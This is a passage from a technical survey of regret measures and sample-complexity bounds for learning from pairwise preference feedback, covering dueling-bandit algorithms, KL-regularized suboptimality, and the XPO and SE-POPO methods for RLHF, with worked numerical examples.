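Yue and colleagues also give two algorithms. The bound for the better one matches the lower bound up to a constant, and the bound for the other is larger by a factor of log N. Both keep a candidate, compare it with every remaining option in turn, and drop an option once it has clearly lost. They need to know T in advance to decide when a loss is clear enough. When one option is left, the algorithm queries it against itself until the end of the run. Their weak regret bound has the same form as their strong regret bound, so it also grows with log T.

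Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that the choice between these losses does not fundamentally change the problem when the length of the run is known. That holds for algorithms that find a winner and then stop exploring, but not for Winner Stays, which never stops exploring and so keeps its weak regret constant.

Chen and Frazier turn Winner Stays into an algorithm for strong regret by adding an exploitation phase after each cycle, during which the algorithm queries the current winner against itself and ignores the labels. Each phase is g times as long as the previous one, so with g = 2 the phases last 2, 4, 8, 16 queries and so on.

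The phases must lengthen, but not too fast. After cycle ℓ, the winner is the wrong response with probability at most ((1 − p)/p)^ℓ, or 0.37^ℓ in the example. The algorithm then commits to the winner for 2^ℓ queries, so the expected number of wasted queries is at most 0.74^ℓ in that cycle and less than 3 over the whole run. If the phases tripled instead, the bound would grow with each cycle and the sum of the bounds would be infinite. The sum is finite only if the phases grow by a factor g smaller than p/(1 − p), about 2.72 here.

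The exploration cycles still add regret. In the example, once A is well ahead, each cycle takes about 3.5 queries on average, none of which compares A with itself. A run of 1,000 queries reaches its ninth cycle and a run of a million reaches its nineteenth, so the number of cycles grows logarithmically with the number of queries.

The developer doesn't know p, so she can't know how large g may safely be. Chen and Frazier used g = 1.1 in their experiments, which is safe whenever the better response in each pair wins at least 52.4% of the time. This value makes progress slow at the start, because the first seven exploitation phases last only one query each. Even so, the algorithm had lower strong regret than seven others on two datasets, one of preferences between 16 kinds of sushi and the other of preferences between five search ranking algorithms.

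### When each loss fits

Average regret fits when somebody bears the consequences of each option. If a clinical trial gives one patient the first treatment and another patient the second, the total harm is the sum of the two shortfalls, which is twice the average regret. Oh and colleagues use clinical trials as their example of a setting where average regret is more useful than weak regret, because the inferior option can have serious side effects. A trial could have zero weak regret while giving half its patients a bad drug indefinitely, provided that the other half got the best one.

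Weak regret fits when the worse option doesn't affect how good the pair is, as with the list of restaurants in a delivery app. Strong regret, defined as the larger shortfall, seems right when one bad response can spoil the whole pair. For instance, if one of two medical answers gives dangerous advice, reading the other may not protect the user. This case is probably rarer, and most papers that use the word "strong" minimize the mean instead.

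None of the three quite fits a user who acts on whichever answer she prefers, if her choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Shown A and B, she loses 0.27 on average, as in the earlier example. Shown A and C, she loses less, 0.119 × 2 or 0.24, because she seldom picks C. Average regret rates the second query as worse, and weak regret rates the two as equal. The dangerous responses for such a user are those that are somewhat worse but often win, and a much worse response does little harm if she can see that it's bad.

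No algorithm for aligning language models seems designed to minimize weak regret. The closest work is *Neural Dueling Bandits*, which defines both average and weak regret for learning from human feedback but doesn't treat language models as a special case. Oh and colleagues also define both but minimize average regret.

The gap probably has two causes. Most comparisons come from paid annotators, who don't rely on either response. Also, much of the theory for language models already counts only the loss of the policy that produces the first response. When regret is measured in reward, weak regret can't exceed that loss, because the better of two responses is at least as good as the first. An algorithm that keeps the first response good therefore also keeps weak regret low, without having to target it.

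Winner Stays itself would not be very useful for choosing among all possible responses. With 1,000 candidates and the same p as in the example, its limit is about 7.4 million bad rounds, and it learns nothing about one response from comparisons between others. A more plausible use is choosing among a handful of finished models by showing users two answers at a time. With five models, the limit is about 209 bad rounds.

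### Rates when the learner generalizes across prompts

An algorithm can share what it learns between prompts by describing each prompt and response with d numbers, called features, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It then has to learn only d weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) reports that a regret of order d√T was known for this setting by 2022, ignoring logarithmic factors. Yue and Joachims' original algorithm, which changed a search engine's settings in random directions and kept the changes that won, had a bound of order T^(3/4). At 10,000 queries, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100, before constants.

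Weak regret loses most of its advantage here. Oh and colleagues cite a lower bound of order √(dT) that applies to both average and weak regret. This is consistent with the constant bound for Winner Stays, which holds for one fixed problem as the run gets longer. The √(dT) bound is for the worst case over all problems, including those in which the best responses are so close that T queries can't separate them. Keeping one favourite in the pair also stops working when the best response differs from prompt to prompt.

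Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, prove a bound of order

d√T/κ + dC/κ

where C is the number of labels that an adversary has flipped, and κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into win probabilities. For the logistic function, κ is p(1 − p) for the most lopsided pair. In the running example this is 0.105, the figure for A against C, so dividing by κ multiplies the bound by about 9.5. If rewards could differ by 10, the factor would be about 22,000. The term with C implies that flipping about √T labels, say 100 out of 10,000, leaves the growth rate unchanged.

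Bounds like these are of little use for runs of realistic size. Average regret can never exceed the reward range times T, so a bound of order d√T becomes informative only when T is larger than d². If a model described each response by d = 4,000 features, T would have to exceed 16 million comparisons, about ten times the 1.5 million that Meta's Llama 2 team started with.

Oh and colleagues replace part of the bound with a term that depends on the variance of the labels, which gives d√(sum of p(1 − p) over all queries) + √(dT). This is smaller when many comparisons are lopsided. But when average regret is low, both responses are close to the best one and so nearly equal. Their labels are then close to coin tosses, with a variance near the maximum of 0.25. For an algorithm that works well, the first term is therefore eventually about half of d√T, which is a modest gain. Their proof also lets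 a neural network learn the features, but the network's width has to grow at least as fast as T⁶, or about 10¹⁸ for 1,000 queries.

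## Scoring a policy that must stay near the reference model: KL-regularized suboptimality

Average, strong and weak regret all measure how far responses fall short of the best one, and a learner can bring each of them to zero by giving the best response every time. Training with a KL penalty aims instead at the highest penalized objective J(π), so the loss that matches it is the KL-regularized suboptimality,

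J(best policy) − J(π)

Cumulative regret then sums this gap over all rounds, usually only for the policy behind the first response.

Developers were already training with the penalized objective when Xiong and colleagues formulated it as a bandit problem in 2023. Earlier theorists had mostly scored policies on reward alone. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) credits Xiong's group with the first provably efficient algorithm for the penalized version.

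### The policy with zero loss

For one prompt, the best policy for the penalized objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the running example with β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | exp(reward/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
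|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.343 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.279 |

The products add up to Z = 2.154. So the zero-loss policy gives B more often than A, and gives C, the worst response, more than a quarter of the time.

The effect of the penalty weight β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling both the rewards and β leaves the policy unchanged. With the rewards fixed, at β = 0.25 the policy chooses A 94.6% of the time, B 5.2% and C 0.2%. At β = 10 the probabilities are 12%, 31% and 57%, close to those of the reference policy.

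Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since it sums over every possible text. Rejection sampling is one way to sample from π* without computing Z. It draws a response from the reference policy and keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − r*)/β), where r* is the highest reward. In the example at β = 1, this keeps every A, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the Cs, or about 29% of all draws. The kept responses follow π* exactly.

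Rejection sampling accepts few draws when the KL penalty is light. Xiong and colleagues give an example with β = 0.1 in which typical responses score 1 point below the best, and only about one draw in 22,000 is accepted. They suggest lowering β in stages, sampling at each stage from the previous stage's policy, so that more than a third of draws are accepted each time. In practice, most developers approximate π* by reinforcement learning or DPO, while theorists usually assume that the learner can compute it for any reward function.

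### Suboptimality is a KL divergence

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

Now put this into J(π). The penalty contains −β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same. Therefore π* really is the best policy, its value is β · ln Z (0.77 in the example), and

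J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*)

With many prompts, the right-hand side is an average over prompts. Xiong and colleagues prove a more general identity in which any learned reward can replace the true one, and this equation is the special case where the learned reward is correct.

The identity makes the loss easy to compute for simple policies. A policy that always answers A has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.343) from the optimum, so its suboptimality is 1.07. Here are some others:

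| Policy | Expected reward lost against always A | Suboptimality at β = 1 | Suboptimality at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 1.07 | 0.014 |
| Always C | 2 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| Reference policy, untrained | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Never A (B 58%, C 42%) | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Optimum for β = 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0 |

At β = 1, always giving the best response, A, is four times as bad as not training at all. It is also worse than a policy that never gives A but keeps some variety. At β = 0.25, always giving A is close to optimal. So nobody can interpret a suboptimality figure without knowing β and the scale of the rewards.

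The loss is also lopsided. KL(π ‖ π*) averages over the responses that π gives, so dropping a response that the optimum often gives adds a limited amount to the loss, while giving one that the optimum almost never gives can add a lot. For example, always answering C at β = 0.25 has a KL divergence of 6.3 from the optimum. This seems a reasonable way to treat a model that occasionally produces something awful, but it doesn't push the model to find a rare excellent answer.

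### What the penalty costs in reward

The optimum at β = 1 has an expected reward of 1.06, which is 0.94 less than always answering A. A learner that follows this optimum has zero KL-regularized regret but loses that much expected reward in every round. At β = 0.25, the loss is 0.056.

A bound on this loss follows from the fact that π* is at least as good, on the penalized objective, as the policy that always gives the best response. If p is the reference probability of the best response, the latter policy pays a penalty of β · ln(1/p). So

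expected reward of π* − β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ r* − β · ln(1/p)

Rearranging, and dropping the KL term because it only helps, gives

r* − expected reward of π* ≤ β · ln(1/p)

For the example this is 2.30 at β = 1 and 0.58 at β = 0.25, both well above the true losses. The first is useless because π* always has at least as much reward as the reference policy, so its loss can't exceed the reference policy's loss of 1.5.

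For a language model the bound looks hopeless at first. The best response may be one exact wording that the reference policy would produce with probability e^(−100), which puts the bound at 100β. But nobody needs that exact wording. The same argument works for any set of good responses. If the reference policy gives a response within δ of the best reward with total probability q, then

r* − expected reward of π* ≤ δ + β · ln(1/q)

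because one could compare π* with the policy that samples from the reference and keeps only those good responses. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are nearly as good as the best. With β = 0.1, the value that Xiong and colleagues used for their experiments on a model with 3 billion parameters, the penalty costs at most δ + 0.46 in reward. Whether 0.46 is a lot depends on the reward model's scale.

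This loss in reward is a bias that more data won't reduce, since a learner who knew all the rewards exactly would still give C 28% of the time at β = 1. A developer can remove it by lowering β, or by releasing a policy that always gives the response with the highest learned reward. Temperature-zero regret measures the suboptimality of that second policy.

### Small errors in the reward cost very little

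Suppose the learner has estimated the rewards with some error and uses the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were correct. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that the suboptimality is at most

(1/β) · average of (estimated reward − true reward)²

where the average is over the responses of a policy in between the learner's and the optimal one. The important part is the square. If the learner thinks C's reward is 0.2 when it is really 0, the suboptimality at β = 1 is 0.0042. If the estimate is 0.1, the suboptimality is 0.0010, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

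Without the KL penalty, an estimation error often has no effect until it changes which response ranks first. The learner then switches from always giving one response to always giving another, and loses the full difference in reward between them. With the penalty, the response probabilities change smoothly with the estimates, and the regularized objective is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small error barely lowers it.

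Squared errors lead to logarithmic regret. After t labels, the typical error in an estimate is proportional to 1/√t, so the squared error is proportional to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over T rounds grows like ln T and is about 10 when T is 10,000. If each round's regret is instead proportional to the error itself, the sum is over 1/√t, which grows like √T and is about 200 for the same T.

Xiong and colleagues did not get this benefit. With d features, their method needs a number of comparisons of order d²/ε² to reach a suboptimality of ε, which is the usual rate for problems without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace the difference to a step in the proof. For a learner with estimated rewards r̂ and policy π̂, the suboptimality is exactly

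(average of r̂ − r under π̂) − (average of r̂ − r under π*) − β · KL(π* ‖ π̂)

In the example where the learner estimates C's reward as 0.2, these terms are 0.064 − 0.056 − 0.004 = 0.004. Earlier proofs deliberately used overestimates, so that the second term could only lower the total, and then dropped both that term and the KL term. This leaves 0.064, fifteen times the true loss. With the smaller error of 0.1, the remainder is 29 times the true loss, so the bound becomes looser relative to the true loss as the learner's error shrinks.

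### Getting data where the errors matter

The error bound averages over the responses of a policy that nobody sampled from, so the learner's labels may cover the wrong responses. The research groups solve this problem differently.

Zhao and colleagues (2024) use two batches. The learner first collects comparisons of responses from the reference policy and fits a reward model. It then collects a second batch using the policy that is optimal for that model, refits on everything, and stops. The first batch has to be large enough to bring the error for every response below β. Once that is true, every policy still in contention gives each response at most e⁴ (about 55) times as often as the second-batch policy, so the second batch covers whatever the learner might still want to know. The two batches need roughly

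D² · e^B/β² and e^B/(β · ε)

comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors. B is the largest reward, and D² measures how much worse the reward model can be on an unusual response than on typical responses from the reference policy. The factor e^B, about 7.4 in the example, comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve.

The penalty for poor coverage, D², affects only the size of the first batch, whereas in earlier analyses it multiplied 1/ε. The method would also suit developers who can't keep annotators waiting while the model trains, because it needs only one update between batches. D² is still a weakness, because if the reference policy almost never gives a certain kind of response, the error on those responses can be huge and the first batch becomes too expensive.

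They also prove that no method can do much better. For ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4, some problem requires at least on the order of

the smaller of 1/(β · ε) and 1/ε²

comparisons, times the logarithm of the number of distinguishable reward functions. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the two quantities are 10,000 and 1,000,000. They are equal when ε = β. The fast rate therefore only helps a developer who wants a suboptimality smaller than the penalty weight, and for coarser targets the penalized problem is as hard as the ordinary one.

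Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoid the coverage condition by using optimism. In each round they add a bonus to the estimated reward of every response, large where the data are thin, so that the adjusted estimate is very likely above the true reward everywhere. They show that the error bound then holds with the average taken over the policy that the learner actually samples from. The learner therefore collects data exactly where its errors would cost something. The resulting regret is of order

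(d/β) · log(N · T)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is their eluder dimension, which is roughly how many times a new observation can surprise a learner who has fitted all the old ones. This was the first logarithmic regret bound for the online version of the problem. The learner in their analysis sees noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons, although they expect the result to carry over with known techniques.

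They offer the result as an explanation of why alignment training needs so little data, noting that some of the best open-source chatbots came from fewer than 100,000 comparisons. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the KL penalty also moves the optimal policy closer to the reference policy. In the example at β = 10, the reference policy already has a suboptimality of only 0.023 before any training.

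### Greedy sampling

Bonuses are hard to compute for neural networks, but Wu and colleagues show that the learner can leave them out under the Bradley-Terry model. In each round, the learner refits the reward function, draws one response from the optimal policy for that function, and compares it with a response from the reference policy. The regret bound still grows logarithmically in T, as it does for general preferences.

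In an ordinary bandit, a learner who always follows its current estimates can abandon the best response for good after some early bad luck. The penalty prevents this. Suppose all rewards, true and estimated, are between 0 and 1. Then exp(r(y)/β) is between 1 and exp(1/β) for every response, and so is Z, because it is an average of these factors. Dividing one by the other gives

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(1/β)

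for every policy that could be optimal for some reward function. Wu and colleagues build their proof on this fact. No candidate ever abandons a response that the reference policy gives, so the learner keeps exploring without trying to.

In the running example the rewards run from 0 to 2, so the limits are exp(−2/β) and exp(2/β). In the worst case, the learner wrongly estimates that A has reward 0 and that B and C both have reward 2. At β = 1 it still produces A 1.5% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, A would appear about 15 times as the first response and 100 times as the second, which is enough to correct the mistake. At β = 0.25, a learner with the same estimates produces A about once in 27,000 rounds, so nearly all the evidence about A has to come from the reference policy's responses.

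The price is a large constant. In the proof, the average in the error bound is over the in-between policy and the data come from the learner's policy. Wu and colleagues go from one to the other by way of the reference policy, and each of the two steps can cost a factor of exp(1/β). Their theorem has a factor of exp(1/β), but the last line of the proof has

(4/β) · exp(2/β + 1)

This factor is about 80 at β = 1 and about 53 billion at β = 0.1. The suboptimality of a single round is at most 2 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.1 the bound gives no information for any run shorter than about 26 billion comparisons, even if the remaining factors were as small as 1. The bound for optimism with numerical rewards has only a factor of 1/β. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the extra factor and leave open whether it is necessary for greedy sampling.

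Some dependence of this kind looks hard to avoid for language models, because training can move them far from the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues mention that in Anthropic's early experiments the KL divergence from the starting model could exceed 25. If the trained model is close to an optimal policy for its reward, the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities must be at least e²⁵, or about 72 billion. The reference policy's responses would then give the learner almost no information about what the trained model produces. The learner's own responses would still be informative, and greedy sampling may work in practice because of them, but that doesn't follow from the ratio argument.

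Wu and colleagues also ran a small simulation. Each prompt and each of the six fixed responses was a list of five random numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner had to estimate a reward that was a fixed combination of prompt and response. With β = 1, they compared greedy sampling with two optimistic learners, one with a smaller bonus and one with a larger bonus, averaging five runs of each. All three learners drew the second response from the reference policy. The regret curves had similar shapes, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret than optimism. Greedy sampling still converged with β at 1/2 and 1/3.

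This is weak evidence about language models. With only six responses and a fairly heavy penalty, the learner presumably keeps sampling every response whatever its current estimates, and these conditions favour greedy sampling most. Wu and colleagues call for large-scale experiments.

### Why log T doesn't break the square-root barrier

A bound of order log T seems to contradict the √T lower bound for unpenalized reward, but the two results use different benchmarks.

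The √T bound comes from near-ties. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one is better by 0.01. After 10,000 comparisons between them, the typical error in the estimated gap is about 0.02, so the learner can't tell which is better. If it always gives the worse response, it loses 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 in reward.

With a KL penalty of β = 1 added, the optimal policy gives the better response 50.25% of the time. A learner that has the gap backwards gives it 49.75% of the time, and its suboptimality is 0.00005 per round, or 0.5 over all 10,000 rounds. The optimal policy gives the worse response almost half the time, so it loses about 50 in reward over the same run. Suboptimality doesn't include this loss because the optimal policy is the benchmark.

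One can put the missing loss back in. Over a whole run, the reward lost against always giving the best response is at most the bias of the penalty plus the KL-regularized regret:

reward lost ≤ T · β · ln(1/p) + (C/β) · log T

Here p is again the reference probability of the best response, and C collects the other factors in the optimistic bound. A small β makes the first term small and the second large. The best β is of order √(log T/T), which makes both terms grow like √(T · log T). So the bound on regret measured by reward alone again has square-root growth, up to a log factor.

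With p = 0.1, C = 1 and T = 10,000, the best β is 0.02. The greedy bound is too large to be useful at that β, because its factor exp(2/β) is e¹⁰⁰. Its log T rate therefore gives little assurance to a developer who cares about reward and plans to use a light penalty, although the greedy method may do better than its bound.

### Which pairs this loss allows

The sum contains only the first policy's loss, so the second response doesn't affect the regret. In the running example at β = 1, a learner who has already found the optimal policy and follows Wu and colleagues' scheme has zero regret from then on. But the annotators see a first response that falls short of A by 0.94 on average and a second that falls short by 1.5. Over 1,000 queries, the average regret is about 1,218. That is more than the 1,000 from spreading the queries evenly over the three pairs, and the scheme never reduces the average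 regret per query.

This may not matter with paid annotators, where the question is whether the pairs produce useful labels. Which labels are useful depends on the loss. The learner only needs to know that A is best to minimize plain reward loss, but to minimize the KL-regularized loss at β = 1 it has to reproduce the optimal probabilities, which requires knowing every gap fairly precisely, including the one between B and C.

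For small errors, the suboptimality is approximately

(1/(4β)) · average of (error in the reward gap)²

where the average is over pairs of responses drawn independently from the optimal policy. An error in a gap therefore matters in proportion to how often the optimal policy would produce that pair. Sampling both responses from a policy close to the optimum puts the labels roughly where the loss needs them. This is how often each scheme produces each pair in the example:

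| Pair | Both from the reference | One optimal, one reference (β = 1) | Both optimal (β = 1) | One optimal, one reference (β = 0.25) | Both optimal (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6% | 14% | 26% | 29% | 10% |
| A and C | 12% | 23% | 19% | 57% | 0.4% |
| B and C | 36% | 31% | 21% | 3% | 0.02% |
| Same response twice | 46% | 31% | 34% | 11% | 90% |

At β = 1, drawing both responses from the optimal policy works well, and taking the second from the reference policy wastes some labels on C. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy nearly always gives A, so 90% of its pairs are useless comparisons of A with itself. Taking the second response from the reference policy then helps by supplying a contrast, but most of the contrasts are with C, which the learner could already rule out. Chen and colleagues object to the reference policy as a permanent opponent partly for this reason, and their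 argument depends on win rates.

A real language model rarely produces the same text twice, so the last row overstates the waste for on-policy pairs. But comparing two responses with nearly the same style and reward is wasteful in a similar way.

Xiong and colleagues use the freedom over the second response more deliberately. If the comparisons collected before the run already cover good responses well, they simply take the second response from the reference policy. Otherwise they choose a second policy whose responses differ from the first policy's in the ways the learner is most uncertain about, subject to the condition

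β · KL(second policy ‖ first policy) ≤ uncertainty about the difference between them

So the second policy may move far from the first only if the learner stands to gain enough information. As the data accumulate and little uncertainty remains, the second policy has to stay close to the first, and both end up near the optimum. This rule achieves the d²/ε² rate without assuming anything about the quality of the earlier comparisons.

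The rule is hard to apply to a neural network because there is no exact formula for its uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues list substitutes already in use. Anthropic compared versions of a model saved at different points in training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Another substitute is best-of-n sampling, in which the learner draws n responses from the first policy and submits the one the reward model scores highest. This keeps the second policy within a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n of the first, or about 1.2 for n = 8. The annotator then tends to compare an ordinary response with a better one. But best-of-n selects responses by the current reward model's score, not its uncertainty, so it can't correct a reward model that is confidently wrong about a kind of response the policy never produces.

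## Scoring a policy by its win rate against an opponent: preference regret

KL-regularized suboptimality and average regret both measure reward, which annotators never report. They only report which response won. Preference regret measures the loss in wins instead:

preference regret = sum over rounds of [P(optimal policy beats the sampler) − P(current policy beats the sampler)]

The optimal policy here is the one with the highest expected reward, without a KL penalty. The sampler's quality doesn't count as a loss.

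The result depends heavily on the opponent. Suppose a policy in the running example always answers B. The reward it loses per response is 1, whoever the opponent is. The last column changes the rewards of A, B and C to 10, 9 and 0, which leaves the gap between A and B at 1:

| Opponent | Shortfall in win probability, rewards 2, 1, 0 | Shortfall in win probability, rewards 10, 9, 0 |
|---|---|---|
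| Always A | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| Always B | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| Always C | 0.150 | 0.00008 |
| Reference policy | 0.182 | 0.092 |

With the original rewards, the win rates against any of these opponents show that B is worse than A. With the stretched rewards, A beats C 99.995% of the time and B beats C 99.988% of the time, so a policy can have almost zero preference regret against C without ever giving the best response.

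The logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, so a reward shortfall of 1 lowers the win probability by at most 0.25. Low reward regret therefore guarantees low preference regret, but a policy with low preference regret can still have high reward regret if the opponent is poorly chosen.

### Where the factor exp(R_max) comes from

Let R_max be the range of the rewards, meaning the largest possible gap between two responses. Chen and colleagues trace an exponential dependence on R_max in earlier guarantees to one step of the standard proof. The proof bounds a learner's regret by the errors in its reward estimates. Labels reveal only win rates, so the proof bounds the error in the estimated win rate first and then converts it:

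error in the reward gap ≈ error in the win rate / slope of the logistic curve at that gap

The bound from Di and colleagues contains the same division by the slope. For large gaps the slope is about exp(−gap), so in the worst case the division multiplies the error by about exp(R_max), which is about 22,000 for a range of 10.

This reflects a real shortage of information, at least if the opponent is weak. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 10, 9 and 0. A learner that compares A directly with B needs about 20 labels to detect the gap between them at two standard errors. If it instead compares each with C and subtracts the win rates, it needs about 120,000 labels for each comparison.

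*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced XPO, one of two algorithms from that year that show the state of the theory before preference regret. XPO draws the second response in each pair from the reference policy and adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of every reference response seen so far. Under DPO's link between probabilities and rewards, lowering these probabilities is equivalent to raising the estimated value of the best penalized policy relative to the reference policy's average reward, so the term works as an optimistic bonus.

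Xie and colleagues also proved that some bonus is necessary. They construct a problem with two responses in which the reference policy almost never gives the better one. If both responses come from the current policy and there is no bonus, then with constant probability every policy stays at least 1/8 short of the best penalized value for

T ≤ ½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds. At β = 0.01 this is about 134,000 rounds. The learner fails because it never sees the good response, which is a different problem from labels that carry no information.

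The other algorithm is Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024), which also adds a bonus on estimated reward. According to Xie and colleagues, its guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in known features and depends exponentially on 1/β, where β is the KL penalty weight, so it weakens as the penalty gets lighter. XPO avoids that dependence, but Chen and colleagues report that its bound still grows exponentially with R_max, and that its designers conjectured that this might be unavoidable.

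### POPO: a bonus on the estimated win rate

Chen and colleagues answer the conjecture in two stages. The first is an algorithm called POPO (Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization), which keeps one sampler throughout the run. In each round it does the following:

1. Draw a prompt, take one response from the current policy and one from the sampler, and collect a label.
2. Choose the reward function that maximizes (log-likelihood of all labels so far) + α · (estimated win rate against the sampler), where the win rate is that of the policy which would be optimal for this reward function under the KL penalty.
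3. Use that policy in the next round.

As in DPO, the learner can do step 2 by training the language model directly. Among the reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, the bonus favors the one that predicts the most wins. If it predicts too many wins, the policy wins less often than expected and the new labels correct the error.

Once a response is almost certain to win, raising its estimated reward barely increases a bonus on the win rate. Suppose the sampler's responses have reward 0 and the labels are consistent with any reward from 5 to 15 for some new response. Moving the estimate from 5 to 15 adds 10 to a reward bonus but only 0.007 to a win-rate bonus. POPO therefore gives almost no bonus for extra reward that would not show up in the labels.

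The proof also becomes simpler. The errors that matter are errors in the predicted win rate between the current policy and the sampler, and the learner collects its labels on exactly those pairs. It never has to divide by the slope of the logistic curve. Apart from constants, the result is

preference regret ≤ √(d · T · log(T/d) · log(|R|/δ)) + β · T · C

where d is the number of features, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, δ the probability that the bound fails, and C the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference policy. The first term grows like √(dT). The second grows in proportion to T unless β is small, because the KL penalty keeps the learner away from the unpenalized optimum.

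The theorem seems to contain a misprint. As printed, α shrinks like 1/√T, but the proof works only if α grows like √T.

### SE-POPO: replacing the sampler at intervals

POPO's bound guarantees little about reward if the sampler is weak. The full algorithm, SE-POPO (SE stands for self-exploring), therefore runs POPO several times. The first run uses the reference policy as the sampler, and each later run uses the output of the previous one, which is a mixture of all the policies from that run. The sampler stays fixed within a run, so the learner has a stable opponent.

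To compute the gain from each run in a simple case, suppose the best response has reward 10, the reference policy's responses have reward 0, and each run ends with a policy that wins 5 percentage points less often than the best response would. Suppose also that any one policy's responses all have the same reward.

| Run | Opponent's reward | Best response wins | Policy wins | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
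| 1 | 0 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 81.4% | 76.4% | 9.7 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 57.5% | 52.5% | 9.8 |

To guarantee a reward of 9.8 against the original opponent, the learner would have to cut its shortfall in win rate from 0.05 to about 0.00001. The average shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, so this would take about 25 million times as many rounds as one of the five runs. The proof by Chen and colleagues requires a gain of only about 1 per run, so they set the number of runs to R_max, rounded up.

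Once the sampler is good, a lemma converts wins into reward. If the candidate's reward is at most 1 above the opponent's, then

reward shortfall ≤ 20 · R_max · (shortfall in win probability)

The lemma holds because such a candidate beats the opponent at most 73% of the time. There are three cases:

- If the best response beats the opponent more than 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by at least 5 percentage points.
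- If the candidate wins less than 45% of the time, they also differ by at least 5 points, because the best response never wins less than half.
- Otherwise all the reward gaps lie between −0.5 and 1.5, where the logistic curve is steep enough to convert directly.

A difference of 5 percentage points multiplied by 20 · R_max gives R_max, and no shortfall can exceed R_max. The constant makes the bound very loose. If the candidate and the opponent both have reward 9 and the best response has reward 10, the lemma's bound on the shortfall is 46, but the true shortfall is 1.

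The condition puts no limit on how good the opponent may be, but it assumes that the best response is at least as good as any of the opponent's. Chen and colleagues suggest that POPO trained against a strong model such as GPT-4o would approach the optimal policy's win rate against it. That would mean little if the policy could not produce responses as good as the strong model's. If the opponent's response scores 10, the best reachable response 2 and the candidate 1, the win rates against the opponent are 0.03% and 0.01%, so the shortfall is again tiny.

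### What the polynomial bound assumes

Combining the runs, Chen and colleagues prove that SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best expected reward after a number of comparisons of order

d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε²

A factor of R_max^7 in the number of comparisons isn't obviously small. If an earlier method's regret has a factor of exp(R_max), the number of comparisons it needs has a factor of exp(2R_max), because regret per round falls only with the square root of the number of rounds. At R_max = 10, that factor is 485 million, compared with 10 million for R_max^7. When R_max is below about 6.6, the exponential factor is smaller.

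The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. For 10,000 rounds this means a β well below 0.01, but the experiments used 0.1.

The linear-preference assumption is harder to accept. Chen and colleagues assume that the win probability is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and the two responses. Under Bradley-Terry, the win probability is a logistic function of a reward difference, so if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the win probability generally isn't. Giving every pair of responses its own feature would satisfy the assumption, but then d would be the number of pairs, and nothing learned about one pair would help with another. An appendix replaces d with a more general measure of how hard the preference functions are to learn, but this measure could also depend on the reward range.

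*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) assumes linear rewards under Bradley-Terry and also bounds preference regret. Its bound contains a factor of e^O(S), where S limits the size of the reward gaps. This may be a weakness of the proof, but it suggests that the exponential factor remains for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

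### The experiments

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example answers. They ran three iterations of data collection and training with prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, using a reward model instead of people to choose the winners. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with DPO repeated in the same three iterations.

The version they trained is simpler than the one they analysed. Its bonus omits the current policy's own response, because generating new responses during training was too slow. The remaining term lowers the probability of the second response relative to the reference. They prove that this change adds at most β/2 times a KL divergence. The sampler is the current policy, and the reference policy also moves to the newest model after each iteration. The bonus weight is zero in the third iteration for both SE-POPO and XPO.

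DPO and XPO used the same sampler, so the main comparison tests the bonus and not the choice of opponent. These are the results after three iterations:

| | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts | 72.37% | 73.01% | 73.33% |
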